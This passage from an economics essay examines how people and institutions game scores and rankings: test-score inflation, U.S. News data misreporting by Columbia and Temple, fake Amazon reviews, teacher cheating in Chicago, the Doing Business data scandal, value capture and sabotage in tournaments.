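When scores set wages, gaming pays best when the weight on polish is one third, where polish and skill contribute equally to the spread of scores. An employer who starts with a weight of 1 has to cut it to almost a tenth before gaming pays less than it did at first. When scores set ranks, cutting the weight always reduces the benefit of gaming. The scores bunch together, so each point carries a candidate past more rivals, but the drop in points per unit of polish always outweighs this.

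The reversal seems to need people to differ in polish before they do any gaming. The bank example has no such differences, since gaming is the only thing that muddies the credit score. If gaming there starts out twice as easy, the bank's response settles at 0.5. Doubling the difficulty then raises the response to 0.68, but gaming still falls by about a third. To predict whether a reform will backfire, an organisation therefore needs to know what is muddying its score, which may be hard to find out.

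The favourable result for ranks also assumes that the value of a place is fixed. If employers pay graduates more because they trust the university's selection, a better admissions test could make a place worth more, and applicants' incentive to raise their scores would again depend on trust in the test. Less gaming also does not always mean better selection. Gans and Kominers find that gaming can improve the sorting of candidates, depending on how prizes rise with rank, and that a perfect metric is not always best for sorting.

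### Tasks that compete for the same effort

Ann's gaming took nothing away from her useful work, but most people have to take the time from something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their main examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication and focus on the basic skills in the test.

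Teaching basic skills is useful, so it isn't gaming in the way that moving sales into December is, but it can do harm by displacing untested skills such as reasoning. If teachers don't mind risk and would teach some of the untested skills anyway, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets the best bonus at the value of the tested work minus the value of the untested work it displaces. Suppose each extra unit of effort on basic skills takes half a unit away from reasoning. If both are worth 1 per unit, the bonus should be 0.5. If reasoning is worth 2, the bonus should be zero, even though basic skills are still worth 1 and the test measures them perfectly. If reasoning is worth more than 2, the formula gives a penalty for good results, but teachers could avoid it by letting results slip, so the best practical bonus is still zero. If teaching basic skills instead makes reasoning easier to teach,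 the bonus should be higher than it would be for basic skills alone.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the extreme example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and without any attention to detail the job is worthless. The builder is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and finds both kinds of work equally tiring, so for a fixed fee he works those hours and divides them as the owner likes. If the owner adds even a small bonus for speed, the builder does best to spend every hour on speed. If the owner penalizes speed, the builder does best to spend every hour on detail, which is also worse than a sensible mixture. The fixed fee is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

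A builder who takes some pride in detail would not abandon it for a tiny bonus, so real contracts have more room for incentives than the case for a fixed fee suggests. That case also assumes the builder will do decent work without a bonus, so a builder who does as little as he can get away with is a problem for it too. It is safer to conclude only that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that manipulation of the measure can take the place of measurement error in their model, and the best incentives then balance the waste against the useful work. The same balance lowered Ann and Ben's best stakes from 1 to 2/3.

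Some evidence from firms fits this account. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of what they sell, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants usually have no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and will look after it, whereas a manager on commission might run it down. They also cite studies of electronics firms, in which the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. These are correlations, and firms choose franchising for other reasons too. According to a column on VoxEU, American states adopted test-based accountability partly to bring "business practices" into schools, while economists were trying to explain why businesses rarely tie pay to objective measures.

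In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, pay rises with each unit of measured performance and nobody competes for rank. Competition for rank shifts effort toward the score in the same way, because an extra point is worth *Wh* in a tournament, just as it is worth the bonus in their model. But while a school board can set a bonus to zero, nobody can do that to the value an eighteen-year-old gets from finishing in the top 150.

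### High-stakes tests and audit tests

In schools, researchers can separate learning from gaming by comparing scores on two tests of roughly the same material. One test carries rewards or penalties, while the other, an *audit test*, carries few or none, so nobody has much reason to prepare for it. If pupils have learned more, scores on both tests should rise, but drilling for the high-stakes test should raise only the scores on that test.

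In 1991, Daniel Koretz, an American specialist in educational testing, and his colleagues reported an early case. A large school district under pressure to raise results had used the same commercial test for several years, then replaced it with a competitor's. Third-grade mathematics results dropped by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years. When the researchers gave pupils the old test again, scores were about half a school year lower than when it had been the official test. Pupils seem to have become familiar with the new test while losing familiarity with the old one, but the district's published results suggested a setback followed by steady improvement.

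The economist Brian Jacob found a similar gap in Chicago, in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005). In 1996 the city began making low-scoring pupils repeat a year and putting schools with poor results on probation. Mathematics and reading scores on the city's test then rose sharply compared with both their earlier trend and scores in other large Midwestern cities, but younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state test. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the city's test and from pupils trying harder on it. Teachers also shifted effort away from science and social studies, where the stakes were low, as the multitask argument predicts.

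A gap between two tests can have causes other than gaming. Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, so the audit test may understate what they know. The tests may also cover different topics, and a school that teaches the topics on its own test well has taught its pupils something. The result from the district in the 1991 study is harder to explain in these ways, because the old test's content had not changed and pupils had once done well on it.

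### Pupils near the pass mark

Most of these incentives were tied to pass marks. A Chicago pupil needed a minimum score to move up a year, and a school needed a minimum share of pupils at a set standard to stay off probation. The federal No Child Left Behind Act extended this approach to the whole country. Each state defined proficiency on its own exams and set yearly targets for the share of proficient pupils, which was supposed to reach 100 per cent by 2014. A school failed if it missed a target overall or for any one of several subgroups. In principle every school could pass, whatever the others scored. By contrast, rank matters in newspaper league tables, in bonuses reserved for the best schools, and in competition for parents who compare results.

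With a pass mark, a teacher's help raises some pupils' chances of passing much more than others'. Suppose the mark is 50 and luck can move a pupil's score by up to 5 points either way, with every amount equally likely. An hour of help that adds one point raises the chance of passing by ten percentage points for a pupil who would otherwise expect to score 48. It doesn't change the chance for pupils who expect 30 or 70, since the first will fail and the second will pass either way. The ten percentage points are the same *h* as in the tournament, measured against a fixed mark instead of a rival. A teacher who cares only about the pass rate should give all her spare time to pupils close to the mark.

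Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this pattern in Chicago after the 1996 reforms and again after No Child Left Behind in 2002. Both times, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. Weak pupils may simply be harder to help, which could explain the pattern even if teachers weren't calculating whom to help. But the requirements were stricter in some grades and years than in others, and Neal and Schanzenbach conclude from this variation that teachers gave more attention to pupils near the current standard.

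The middle pupils may really have learned more, but the share of pupils who pass becomes a worse guide to how well a school teaches, because it can rise while the weakest pupils get less help. Ranking schools by their average score would remove the pass mark and count a point gained by any pupil equally. Teachers would then have a reason to concentrate on the pupils whose scores are easiest to raise, who may or may not be the weakest. Ranking schools by the share who pass would keep the problem of the pass mark and add another, because no school could stop trying to raise its share once it was safely above a target.

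### When scores rise because pupils learn more

In the tournament model, useful effort and gaming both rise with the stakes, so inflated scores and real learning should often appear together. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob found evidence of real learning in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011). They used the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey test that makes a good audit test because it has no consequences for pupils or schools. No Child Left Behind changed less in states that already had their own accountability systems. By 2007, fourth-grade mathematics scores had risen by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation more in the other states than in these. Eighth-grade mathematics also showed some improvement, especially among low achievers, but fourth-grade reading showed none.

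This is a success for accountability, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that a measure becomes worthless once it is a target. It also differs from the Chicago results for weak pupils, which may reflect how that city's schools responded. The comparison assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have followed similar trends.

*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), by David Deming, Sarah Cohodes and colleagues, followed Texas pupils into adulthood to judge the effects of school ratings by later education and earnings rather than by test scores alone. In the 1990s the state rated its high schools largely by the share of pupils who passed its exam. Schools in danger of the lowest rating taught weak pupils more, and their pupils did better in the exam, were more likely to attend a four-year college, and earned more at 25. Schools close to a higher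 rating instead classified more low-scoring pupils as having special needs, which kept their results out of the rating. Low-scoring pupils at these schools later completed less education and earned less.

Earnings are a better test of learning than another exam, because schools cannot drill pupils for them. But earnings are partly positional, so if a Texan gets a job ahead of somebody else because her school improved, her higher wage overstates the gain to society. The better exam results and extra schooling make it likely that pupils also learned something useful, though the study cannot show how much of the extra pay came from skill rather than from moving ahead of other people.

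## How ranked organisations alter their data, their spending and their aims

A Texas school could improve its rating by classifying a low-scoring pupil as having special needs, without any pupil learning more. U.S. News & World Report has ranked American universities since the 1980s, largely on figures the universities supply. A university can similarly improve these figures by changing what it does, what it counts or what it reports.

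### Spending on what the formula counts

Class size made up 8 per cent of the U.S. News score in the list published in 2021. The formula sorted classes into five bands by size and gave more weight to the smaller bands, with the most for classes of fewer than 20 students. A university with ten seminars of 24 students could hire more teachers and split the groups. Without hiring anyone, it could also cap eight of the seminars at 19 and put the remaining 88 students into two classes of 44. The share of classes in the best band would then rise from zero to 80 per cent, but the average student's class would grow from 24 to 28.

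The blog Experimental History lists capping classes at 19 students among several legal tactics for raising a university's rank. Universities asked alumni for tiny donations because the ranking formula counted how many gave, and Baylor University paid freshmen it had already admitted to retake the SAT. Richard Freeland, president of Northeastern University from 1996 to 2006, had researchers work out the formula and planned the university's strategy around it. He encouraged more applications so that Northeastern could reject more people and look more selective. Northeastern climbed from 162nd to 98th. The blog is hostile to Freeland, but he told Boston Magazine that the effort was systematic and that the system "invites gaming".

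Northeastern also lobbied U.S. News to change the formula. *Contesting Fake News* (Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2023) models this kind of influence as a contest in which two firms of fixed quality spend money to make a ranking more or less precise. Precision helps the better firm come first, so the weaker firm may want a noisier ranking. But it does not want a completely uninformative one, because customers who cannot tell the two products apart will buy the cheaper one.

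### Law schools and the effect of past rank

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members for an article on how law schools respond to the U.S. News rankings. They found that most schools had strategies to manipulate their rank and that many were spending heavily in a kind of arms race, according to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*. Their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on more than 200 interviews, including some with students.

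Much of what schools did to improve their U.S. News rankings broke no rule. They moved scholarship money from applicants who needed it to applicants with high admission-test scores. They steered weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose students U.S. News left out of its test-score averages until 2009. Some asked professors to take leave in the spring, because the formula counted teachers in the autumn. Many posted glossy brochures to the deans and professors at other schools who filled in the reputation survey.

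Schools had more room to manipulate their employment figures. A school could once count a graduate working in a beauty salon the same way as one working in a law firm. GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an article about the book of the same name, reports that U.S. News and the American Bar Association have since tightened the rules. Sauder doubted that this would change much and called it "a continual game". Interviews can't establish how common each tactic was, and deans may exaggerate what their rivals do. But many deans also described their own schools, which they had little reason to make look bad.

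Rank also affects later scores. Until 2023, two opinion surveys, one of academics and one of lawyers and judges, made up 40 per cent of a law school's score. Hardly anyone knows all of the nearly 200 law schools well, so it is easy for respondents to rely on last year's ranking. Espeland and Sauder found that a school's past rank helped predict its later reputation scores. Bastedo and Bowman (2010) found a similar effect among universities in general. A school that games its way up can therefore keep some of the gain in later years without gaming again.

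Applicants add to the effect. Sauder and Lancaster, in *Do Rankings Matter?*, treat rank as a signal that influences where applicants go and whom schools can admit. If a higher rank brings stronger applicants, the next year's test scores also rise, and the school comes closer to deserving its rank. A ranking can therefore become more accurate by changing the schools it ranks, even if it was wrong at first.

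### Columbia's figures

Columbia University rose from 18th place in the U.S. News ranking in 1988 to joint second in 2021. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022), Michael Thaddeus, a professor of mathematics at Columbia, compared the figures behind that position with others that the university had made public or given to the government. Every discrepancy he found favoured Columbia.

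| Measure | Weight in the score | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 8% for class size as a whole | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more | (as above) | 8.9% | 10.6–12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | 96% at most |
| Faculty who are full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per teacher | 1% | 6 | 8–11 |

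Thaddeus built a spreadsheet of class sizes from the enrolments listed in the online course directory. The directory didn't show whether undergraduates had taken any of 939 graduate-level classes, so he calculated the percentages twice, once with all of those classes and once with none. Neither result came near 82.5 per cent. Columbia's own figures for autumn 2021, released in September 2022, put the share at about 57 per cent, lower than both of his estimates.

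The gap in full-time faculty came almost entirely from the number of part-time teachers outside medicine, which Columbia reported as 1,662 to the government but 173 to U.S. News. Thaddeus argued that Columbia's figure for spending on instruction included much of the $1.2 billion a year its medical centre spent on treating patients. Columbia's graduation rates left out its many transfer students, and including them would have lowered several of the outcome measures. In a second paper, Thaddeus (2022) alleged similar misreporting about the university's graduate engineering programmes.

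The measures in the table carry only 13 per cent of the total weight, but small differences matter when the leading universities' scores are close. Most leading universities publish a standard set of figures called the Common Data Set, which shows that some of their teachers lack doctorates. Columbia did not publish one, and Thaddeus points out that the others put themselves at a disadvantage by being open.

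Columbia submitted no data in 2022 while it reviewed its figures. In September, its provost, Mary Boyce, blamed "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for the figures on class size and degrees, in a statement quoted in I Love the Upper West Side's *Following Controversy, Columbia Drops to No. 18 on U.S. News List*. That month U.S. News ranked Columbia 18th, using other data where it could. The drop of 16 places reflects the missing submission as well as the corrected figures, so it is a poor measure of how much the false figures had raised Columbia's rank. In Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky-high value of Ivy League* (2022), Thaddeus calls it ridiculous to conclude from the new rank that Columbia is worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley.

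In June 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students who said the false figures had enticed them to enrol and let the university overcharge them. Columbia denied wrongdoing, Stempel reported for Reuters. The settlement covers about 22,000 former students, who would each get roughly $273 if all of them applied, according to TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025).

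Many schools besides Columbia have given U.S. News incorrect data. When Experimental History looked, the U.S. News website listed 69 schools that had admitted doing so within three years, and nearly all the errors had made the school look better. The engineering school at the University of California, Riverside, for instance, had reported $68.3 million of research spending instead of $30.9 million. This pattern can arise without anyone lying, because a university that checks figures that look too low, but not those that look too high, will end up with errors in its own favour.

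U.S. News ranked the online MBA at Temple University's Fox School of Business first in the country four years in a row. The school had claimed that every new student on the programme had submitted a score on the GMAT, the standard admission test, when only about a fifth had. The ranking formula penalised programmes with too few scores. In November 2021 a federal jury convicted Moshe Porat, the school's former dean, of wire fraud and conspiracy. The judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and fined him $250,000.

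### Withdrawals and new formulas

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had come first in every U.S. News law ranking, announced that it would stop supplying data. Harvard followed that day, and more than 40 law schools had joined them within months. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula gave too little credit for graduates on school-funded public-interest fellowships. She also complained that it rewarded schools for spending scholarship money on applicants with high test scores instead of those in financial need.

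Law schools that stopped cooperating with U.S. News stayed in its rankings, because it could use figures that the American Bar Association requires them to publish. In 2023 U.S. News changed its formula. It cut the weight of opinion surveys from 40 to 25 per cent of the score, and that of students' test scores and grades from about 20 to 9 per cent. It raised the weight of employment ten months after graduation from 14 to 33 per cent and dropped spending per student. The data behind the new formula are probably harder to fake, and they are closer to what applicants want to know. But U.S. News also began giving full credit for long-term jobs that schools fund themselves. This met Yale's complaint, but it also lets any school with enough money raise its employment figure by funding jobs for its own graduates.

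A few months later, U.S. News dropped class size, teachers' degrees and alumni giving from its undergraduate formula, so two of the figures that Columbia had got wrong no longer counted. Northeastern, which had reached 44th, fell to 53rd, and Experimental History attributes the drop to the new formula.

International rankings depend more on research, and universities can also raise their research scores without doing more research. The Shanghai ranking bases a fifth of its score on how many of a university's researchers are on the data company Clarivate's list of Highly Cited Researchers. In 2011 the journal *Science* reported that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering such researchers about $72,000 a year to take a part-time post and list the university as a second affiliation on their papers. In 2024 Clarivate excluded more than 2,000 candidates from its list over concerns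 about how they had built up their publications and citations.

In *Gaming the Metrics?* (2025), Lokman Meho examined 18 universities in India, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates whose output had soared. Over the same period, the share of their papers with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author fell sharply. Meho also found authors with implausibly many papers, dense networks of mutual citation and rising retractions. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, such as a new policy of joining large collaborations, but together they are hard to explain without some effort to raise the counts.

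A few universities have left these rankings too. The University of Zurich withdrew from the Times Higher Education ranking in 2024, saying that such lists encourage universities to publish more papers rather than better ones. Sorbonne University announced in 2025 that it would stop taking part from 2026.

### What applicants get from a ranking

Without rankings, applicants would have to rely more on brochures and established prestige. A university's brochure is no more reliable than the figures it sends to U.S. News, and prestige mostly helps applicants whose families already know which universities have it. Rankings give other applicants somewhere to start. They also put pressure on weak institutions to explain poor results, such as when few of a law school's graduates find work as lawyers.

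Rankings can also make lying easier to detect. U.S. News published Columbia's claims, so Thaddeus could check them against the course directory and the data Columbia gave the government. The Common Data Set, which U.S. News helps organise, makes similar checks possible at most other leading universities.

However, a publisher can release data on organisations without ranking them. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, found that moving up one place in U.S. News raised a college's applications by about 1 per cent. When U.S. News listed colleges alphabetically with the same kind of information, applications did not respond. Readers apparently paid attention to the order and not to the data behind it. Publishing only the data might therefore reduce gaming, but it might also leave many applicants no better informed, because they wouldn't read it.

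### Merger advice and Amazon reviews

Companies choosing a bank to advise on a merger can consult *league tables*, which rank banks by the total value of the deals they worked on. A bank usually gets credit for a deal's full value, however little it did. A bank that only writes a fairness opinion, a letter telling shareholders that the price is reasonable, can get the same credit for a $10 billion merger as the bank that negotiated it.

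François Derrien and Olivier Dessaint (2018), in *The Effects of Investment Bank Rankings*, found that a bank's rank affects its later market share beyond what other factors would predict. When banks have more to gain from a higher rank, they cut their fees and provide more fairness opinions. They falsify nothing, and clients may welcome the lower fees, but the rankings become a worse guide for later clients who use them to judge which banks companies trust with difficult deals.

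Amazon sellers compete in a similar way for ratings and high placement in search results, and some buy reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio watched private Facebook groups where sellers recruited customers to buy a product, leave a five-star review and get a refund. The researchers could see which products sellers were recruiting for, so they didn't have to guess from the text which reviews were fake. They followed about 1,500 of these products on Amazon.

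Ratings and sales rose while sellers were buying reviews. Something else, such as advertising, could have raised sales, so the study also looked at a brief period when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who happened to be buying reviews then benefited much less, which suggests that the reviews themselves had been raising sales.

Buying reviews might do little harm if sellers did it to get good new products noticed, as they do with advertising. He and colleagues tested this by looking at what happened to ratings after sellers stopped buying reviews. Average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products, so it seems that the sellers who bought reviews mostly had poor products. In terms of the two-person tournament, the contestants who were better at gaming the measure were often worse sellers.

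### Teachers who changed the answers

In *Rotten Apples*, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) looked for teachers in Chicago who had changed their pupils' answers or supplied them. They searched several years of test records for two signs. The first was a class whose scores jumped in one year and fell back the next, since gains from real learning should mostly last, while gains from altered answers would not. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers to hard questions late in the test, or weak pupils missing easy questions and getting hard ones right.

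Either sign can appear in an honest class. A good teacher may produce a large gain that pupils lose under the next teacher, and pupils taught the same lessons may make the same mistakes. But in honest classes, the two signs should be largely unrelated. Jacob and Levitt found that scores jumped and then fell back far more often in classes with very suspicious answers than in other classes. From that excess, they estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating became more common when the stakes rose.

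In 2002 the school system allowed a test of the method and retested about 120 classrooms, with its own staff handling the papers. Scores fell steeply in the classes the method had flagged but held up in classes with large gains and ordinary answer patterns. The retest therefore cleared some very good teachers and caught dishonest ones. The estimate is a minimum because the method would have missed a teacher who changed only a few answers and varied them.

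### When the publisher has a stake

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a firm. Governments took their rankings seriously. In 2012, Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th to 20th by 2018. A country could climb through real reforms, but the report covered only certain rules as they applied to a standard firm, usually in the largest city. A government could therefore concentrate on those rules.

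In this case the publisher's staff changed the figures too. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that China had been heading for 85th place in the 2018 edition, down from 78th. It found that the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and aides to its president had pressed the team, which altered some of the data, and China stayed at 78th. The Bank was then asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. WilmerHale also found irregularities in Saudi Arabia's figures for the 2020 edition. Georgieva denied wrongdoing, and the International Monetary Fund, which she then headed, kept her in office. The Bank ended *Doing Business* on the day it released the findings. Its successor, *Business Ready*, first published in 2024, scores economies by topic without an overall ranking.

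Even a publisher with no ties to anyone it ranks has to sell its rankings. Critics of U.S. News have long suspected that it changes its formula partly because readers would have no reason to return to a list that never changed. Shi, Dearden and Lai (2024), in *Shuffling as a Sales Tactic*, say there is little direct evidence of this because publishers keep their methods private. They therefore studied the incentive with a model and a laboratory experiment.

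In the experiment, a buyer chooses between two products. Product A is always worth 100. Product B is worth 250 one time in five and otherwise nothing. A publisher ranks the products, and the one ranked first is worth another 250 to its owner, just as a degree from a top-ranked university carries prestige whatever the teaching is like. The publisher announces how it will rank the products, and the buyer decides whether to pay to see the result.

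If the publisher always ranks the better product first, a buyer who sees the ranking can expect a value of 380, before subtracting its price. Without the ranking, her best choice is A, with an expected value of 300, so the ranking is worth 80 to her. If the publisher instead ranks B first in half the cases where B is worthless, her expected value with the ranking falls to 340, but without it she can expect only 200, so she will pay up to 140 for the less accurate ranking.

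In the experiment, 316 students at a Chinese university played the two roles. When the top place was worth 250, publishers chose this half-shuffled method more often than any other, 53 per cent of the time when the ranking cost 5 and 68 per cent when it cost 110. At the lower price, an honest ranking would also have been worth buying, but publishers chose one only 8 per cent of the time. When the top place was worth only 55, an honest ranking was the most common choice, but publishers still chose it only about 30 per cent of the time.

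The experiment assumes that prestige is larger than the usual difference between the products and that the publisher earns nothing from being reliable. Its result makes the suspicion about U.S. News plausible but doesn't confirm it. The 2023 changes moved many universities in the rankings and no doubt attracted readers, but they also removed figures that universities had been gaming. Outsiders can't easily tell whether attracting readers or preventing gaming was the stronger motive.

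### When the measure becomes the aim

A dean who caps seminars at 19 students may still know that the cap does nothing for teaching. *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes people who lose that awareness. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and she lets that version take over her decisions. One of Nguyen's examples comes from Espeland and Sauder. Applicants once had to work out what they wanted from a law school, such as a certain kind of training or a place that shared their politics. Many now assume they want the highest-ranked school that will admit them.

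This goes further than gaming, because someone who games a measure still has a purpose of her own that is separate from it. It can also happen when no institution offers a reward. Adam Mastroianni recalls in Experimental History that he stayed late in his college library because other students did. He counted his hours there because they were easier to measure than learning, and he spent many of them on Facebook.

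Nguyen objects that institutions design their measures to mean the same thing everywhere, which leaves out whatever is particular to one person or place. But simple aims have advantages. A runner who wants to beat her best time may train more happily than one who wants to be healthy, and she can return to the larger aim of health whenever she likes. Value capture seems most worrying when she can no longer do that, or when everyone around her has adopted the same number.

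In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong but thinks it is unclear what. A measure leaves things out by definition, but people often have to rely on one, so Neth asks when maximising a measure makes things worse by the standard of what people value. He uses a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell built to study AI systems. In this model, resources are limited and the measure covers only some of the features that matter. Anyone who keeps maximising the measure will eventually push all the other features to their minimum, because the resources they use could be used to raise the measure instead.

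Whether maximising the measured feature does harm depends on the starting point. In one of Neth's examples, total value is the sum of two features, only one of which is measured. The highest possible total is about 6.64, with each feature at about 3.32. Maximising the measured feature raises it to about 4.25 and reduces the other to zero. The total therefore falls substantially if both features started at 3, but rises slightly if both started at 2. Neth's condition for harm, *Actual Balance*, is that some unmeasured feature starts high enough that reducing it to its minimum would leave things worse than they were, whatever happened to the measure.

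The condition may explain why the same ranking could help a weak institution and harm a strong one. A law school that does well at both teaching and supporting its graduates' careers could lose far more by concentrating on careers than one that neglects both. The condition also fits the Texas high schools, where the pressure did the most good at schools in danger of the lowest rating, though differences in how easily schools could reclassify pupils may have mattered as much.

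The result describes only the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm begins. Neth suggests pursuing the measure while things are improving overall and stopping when they start to get worse. This requires someone who can still recognise that change, and people who have let the measure replace their own values are badly placed to do so. The model also leaves out rivals. A university that notices the harm and stops on its own will fall in the ranking and may lose applicants and donations to universities that continue.

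## Lowering rivals instead of improving

Drilling for a test, moving sales into December and misreporting class sizes all raise a competitor's own score. Someone competing for rank can also move up by lowering a rival's score. Economists call this *sabotage*. It includes destroying a colleague's work, withholding useful information from her, spreading rumours about her and marking her down in a peer review.

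### Why a rival's lost point is as good as a gained one

In Ann and Ben's contest, the higher score wins the prize, so only the gap between the scores matters. Adding a point to her own score is worth *Wh* to Ann, and so is taking a point off Ben's. If the firm paid for each sale, or promoted everyone who sold more than a fixed amount, Ben's score would not affect Ann's reward and she would gain nothing by lowering it. The amount must be fixed in advance, because if examiners set a pass mark afterwards so that 15 per cent of candidates pass, the exam is a contest for rank.

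The economist Edward Lazear developed this argument in 1989. In the two-person tournament, suppose each unit of sabotage, *s*, destroys one unit of the rival's output, and the strain on the saboteur is *s*²/(2*m*), where *m* is the ease of sabotage. Ann sabotages until *s*/*m* = *Wh*, so *s* = *mWh*. With *Wh* = 1, *v* = 1 and *m* = 0.5, each contestant produces 1 unit and loses half of it to the other's sabotage. Each also bears a strain of 0.5 from work and 0.25 from sabotage, so the net value per person is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. An equal amount of gaming left a net value of +0.25 because it wasted effort but destroyed no output.

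The best prize is then about 3.3 instead of 10, and it yields a net value of only 0.08. If sabotage were as easy as work (*m* = 1), each contestant would destroy as much as she produced, and the firm would do best to offer no prize. A firm whose workers can easily damage each other's output therefore has a reason to keep differences in pay small.

Sabotage is less tempting in a large contest. Ten extra points might move a university applicant past twenty others, but taking ten points from one of those twenty moves her up by one place at most. Sabotage is a greater danger when a few colleagues want the same promotion or two teams are playing a match.

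### Why the ablest are the likeliest targets

The economist Kong-Pin Chen argued in 2003 that the most able workers attract the most sabotage. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are competing for one promotion. Cara can expect a score of 12, Ann 10 and Ben 4, and luck can change the gap between any two of them by up to 5 points. Ben cannot catch Ann, so she gains nothing by lowering his score. If every change within that range is equally likely, Ann has a 30 per cent chance of beating Cara, and taking two points off Cara's score would raise it to 50 per cent.

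Sabotage aimed at the strongest competitor is especially harmful to a ranking meant to identify the best. If coworkers sabotage a firm's most productive worker, the firm loses some of her output and her recorded score understates her ability. She may even decide that it is safer not to get too far ahead.

### Envelopes and a $25 prize

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, tested the effect of sabotage on real work. In groups of eight, 160 students spent half an hour completing form letters and putting them in envelopes they addressed by hand. Each student then counted the other seven students' envelopes and rated their quality. A supervisor also counted and rated the envelopes. Later, a US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the results assessed them all again.

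Students paid $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality, made 13.65 envelopes on average. In a second condition, the best producer in each group also won $25, and only the supervisor's assessment counted. Average output rose to 14.775 envelopes, though the increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a third condition, pay and the prize depended on the average of all eight assessments, so students could improve their chances of winning by marking their rivals down. Average output fell to 12.3 envelopes, lower than when there was no prize.

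The students marked each other down when it could help them win. They credited each other with about two fewer good envelopes per person than the letter carrier did, and nine times a student reported that a rival had produced nothing. They mainly undercounted people who had made more envelopes than they had. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that a rival who was four envelopes ahead would appear to be only three ahead. Students on piece rates, who had nothing to gain from undercounting, if anything rated each other a little generously.

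Nobody tore up any envelopes, so output fell because students made fewer of them. Only 60 per cent of students in the third condition said they had expected the others to count honestly, compared with almost 90 per cent overall. Once Carpenter and colleagues allow for these expectations, the drop in quality-adjusted output disappears. They conclude that students worked less because they expected others to cheat them. That is plausible, but students reported their expectations at the end, after they had counted one another's envelopes. Some may have assumed that others had behaved as they had, or wanted an excuse for making so few envelopes.

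Bigger prizes also seem to bring more sabotage. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) ran repeated laboratory contests and found that effort and sabotage were both higher when the winner earned more relative to the loser, as the formulas *a* = *Wh* and *s* = *mWh* predict. Participants sabotaged less when the experimenters called it "sabotage", so they were not responding to money alone. Those in the role of employer chose tournaments more often when sabotage was impossible.

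Outside the laboratory, a 1998 survey of Australian manufacturing by Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, found that workers put less effort into helping one another where promotion incentives were strong. Not helping is much easier to excuse than reporting a false count, and a manager may never notice it.

### Sabotage for rank alone

Some people will pay to lower a rival's score even when the winner gets no money. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2013), 585 students in Rennes and Lyon did a dull task, decoding numbers into letters. They worked in groups of three for ten two-minute periods, with new groups each time. They received about €1 per period however much they did, and they could read a magazine instead.

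Some students saw only their own score, while others also saw their rank and the scores of the other two. In two further conditions, students saw the ranking and could then spend part of their wage to change it, either by buying points for themselves or by paying to take points from the others, at five cents a point. Victims of sabotage could not see who had taken their points.

| Condition | Average score from work | Average final score | Share of periods with no work |
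|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 23.15 | 23.15 | 7.77% |
| Ranks shown | 28.84 | 28.84 | 0.60% |
| Ranks shown, own points for sale | 28.14 | 28.99 | 6.17% |
| Ranks shown, sabotage possible | 25.51 | 25.09 | 8.19% |

Showing students their ranks raised output by about a quarter at no extra cost to an employer. Most of this gain disappeared when students could sabotage each other. The final score was 3.75 points lower than with ranks alone. Sabotage removed only 0.42 of those points, and the other 3.33 were lost because students did less work. As with the envelopes, the threat of sabotage did more harm than the sabotage itself. Even students who neither sabotaged anyone nor were sabotaged worked less in this condition, which Charness and colleagues attribute to the hostile environment.

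Letting students buy points for themselves hardly reduced effort. In any given period, about 15 per cent of students bought points and 7 per cent used sabotage. Over all ten periods, about 35 per cent of the students in each condition did so at least once. Charness and colleagues also ran versions that displayed a gold medal for the winner and a donkey hat for the loser. In these versions, the share of students who ever sabotaged rose to 51 per cent, and the average amount of sabotage more than doubled.

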